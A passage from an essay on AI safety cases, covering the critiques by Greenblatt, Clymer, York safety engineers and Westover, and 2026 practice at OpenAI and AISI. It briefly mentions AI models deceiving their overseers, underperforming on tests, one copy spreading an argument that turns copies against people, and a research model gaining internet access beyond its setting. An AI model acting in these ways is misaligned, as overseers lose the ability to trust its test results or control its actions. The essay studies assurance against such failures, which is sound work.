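Joshua Clymer is more hopeful, though he didn't expect companies to have high assurance about extinction-level risks for at least five years. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, he describes a case that might give people more than 90% confidence in a superintelligence. Developers start with an AI they trust on a limited range of tasks, have it build and assess a more capable successor, then repeat the process with that successor. This argument uses the same induction as amplification and is open to the same objection.

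### Looking only for reassurance

Greenblatt also worries that writing a safety case harms researchers' judgement, because they have to argue that a model is safe. There is a precedent in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that many of those involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

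Clymer reports the opposite effect. Trying to construct safety cases made him more aware of failures too rare to show up in tests. For example, one copy of a model might come across an argument that turns it against people and then repeat it to all the other copies. He concluded that developers may need a varied group of AI models that don't all fail in the same way. The two effects are compatible, because a company with a release date has a reason to stop looking for gaps in its safety case even if a researcher can learn a lot by looking for them.

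Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Their objection shows that AI researchers had skipped some of the history, but not that an opposing argument is a bad idea. The debate approach to alignment also depends on the hope that an opponent will find what the author leaves out.

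Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. They dislike documents that merely approve a decision as much as he does, and call them "paper safety". This part of the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a safety case. But Greenblatt would still doubt that companies could make a strong case within about four years, or that they would slow down if they couldn't. He prefers risk reports, in which companies describe the dangers they have found without having to conclude that a model is safe.

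### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method's substance. Most AI safety cases concern whether to release a finished model. In aviation, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions from the beginning of its design, not just because it passed its tests. An AI developer should similarly explain how its choices of training data and methods reduced the risk, and keep revising the case until it retires the model.

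They also find mistakes in how some researchers build the arguments. One template for cyber risks attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. The explanation is needed because a model's failure on 100 hacking tests, for example, supports the claim only if the tests resemble real attacks and the model performed as well as it could. Researchers have to argue for both conditions.

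Some AI researchers answer that safety engineering is the wrong model because it deals mainly with the complexity of systems that people designed. A neural network has a fairly simple design, but nobody fully understands its contents, and it may have a reason to deceive its overseers. Feakins and colleagues accept that some methods won't transfer, including much of formal verification. But their advice about recording decisions during training doesn't depend on the comparison with aircraft, and it is particularly relevant if tests of a finished model can't reveal deception.

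### Safety cases at AI companies in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed to making safety cases when their models reached certain risk thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed them for training as well, stating that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new kinds of complexity appear at each level of AI capability.

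OpenAI published these guidelines while it was pausing the training of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another review before public release. These reviews are much closer to what the York engineers want than a single argument at release, but their value depends on whether OpenAI actually holds back a model when the argument for its safety is weak.

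*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AISI, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. The institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements. It wants to work with companies to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes relying on safety cases to control the speed of AI development. Under this policy, a company must halt development if outside auditors find its argument unconvincing. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and the institute's assessment of its own sketch supports this view. Strict auditors would therefore make companies stop. But Westover expects companies to continue dangerous development with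 the auditors' approval, because the arguments will be confusing and the pressure to continue will be strong.

He also argues that knowing exactly which releases are dangerous wouldn't be enough, because someone could steal a company's algorithms before it released anything. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. As a temporary measure, he would prefer a simple rule, such as a ban on using AI models less than six months old for AI research. This is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge an argument, but it would treat careful and careless companies alike.

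### Has a safety case settled a dispute?

There seems to be no public example of a safety case settling a major dispute between alignment agendas. *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate from August 2026, more than a year after Irving helped write the institute's sketch. Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

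The 2025 sketch couldn't have settled this question, since it leaves out high-stakes settings and extremely superhuman AI. It does show where Irving and Yudkowsky might disagree about the more modest goal of an AI that does alignment research. Irving and his colleagues thought such an AI could plausibly work in a low-stakes setting. Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that the work itself makes such an AI dangerous. If he still thinks so, he would reject claim 4 for any AI capable enough to make a difference, even if theorists proved everything they hope to prove about debate.
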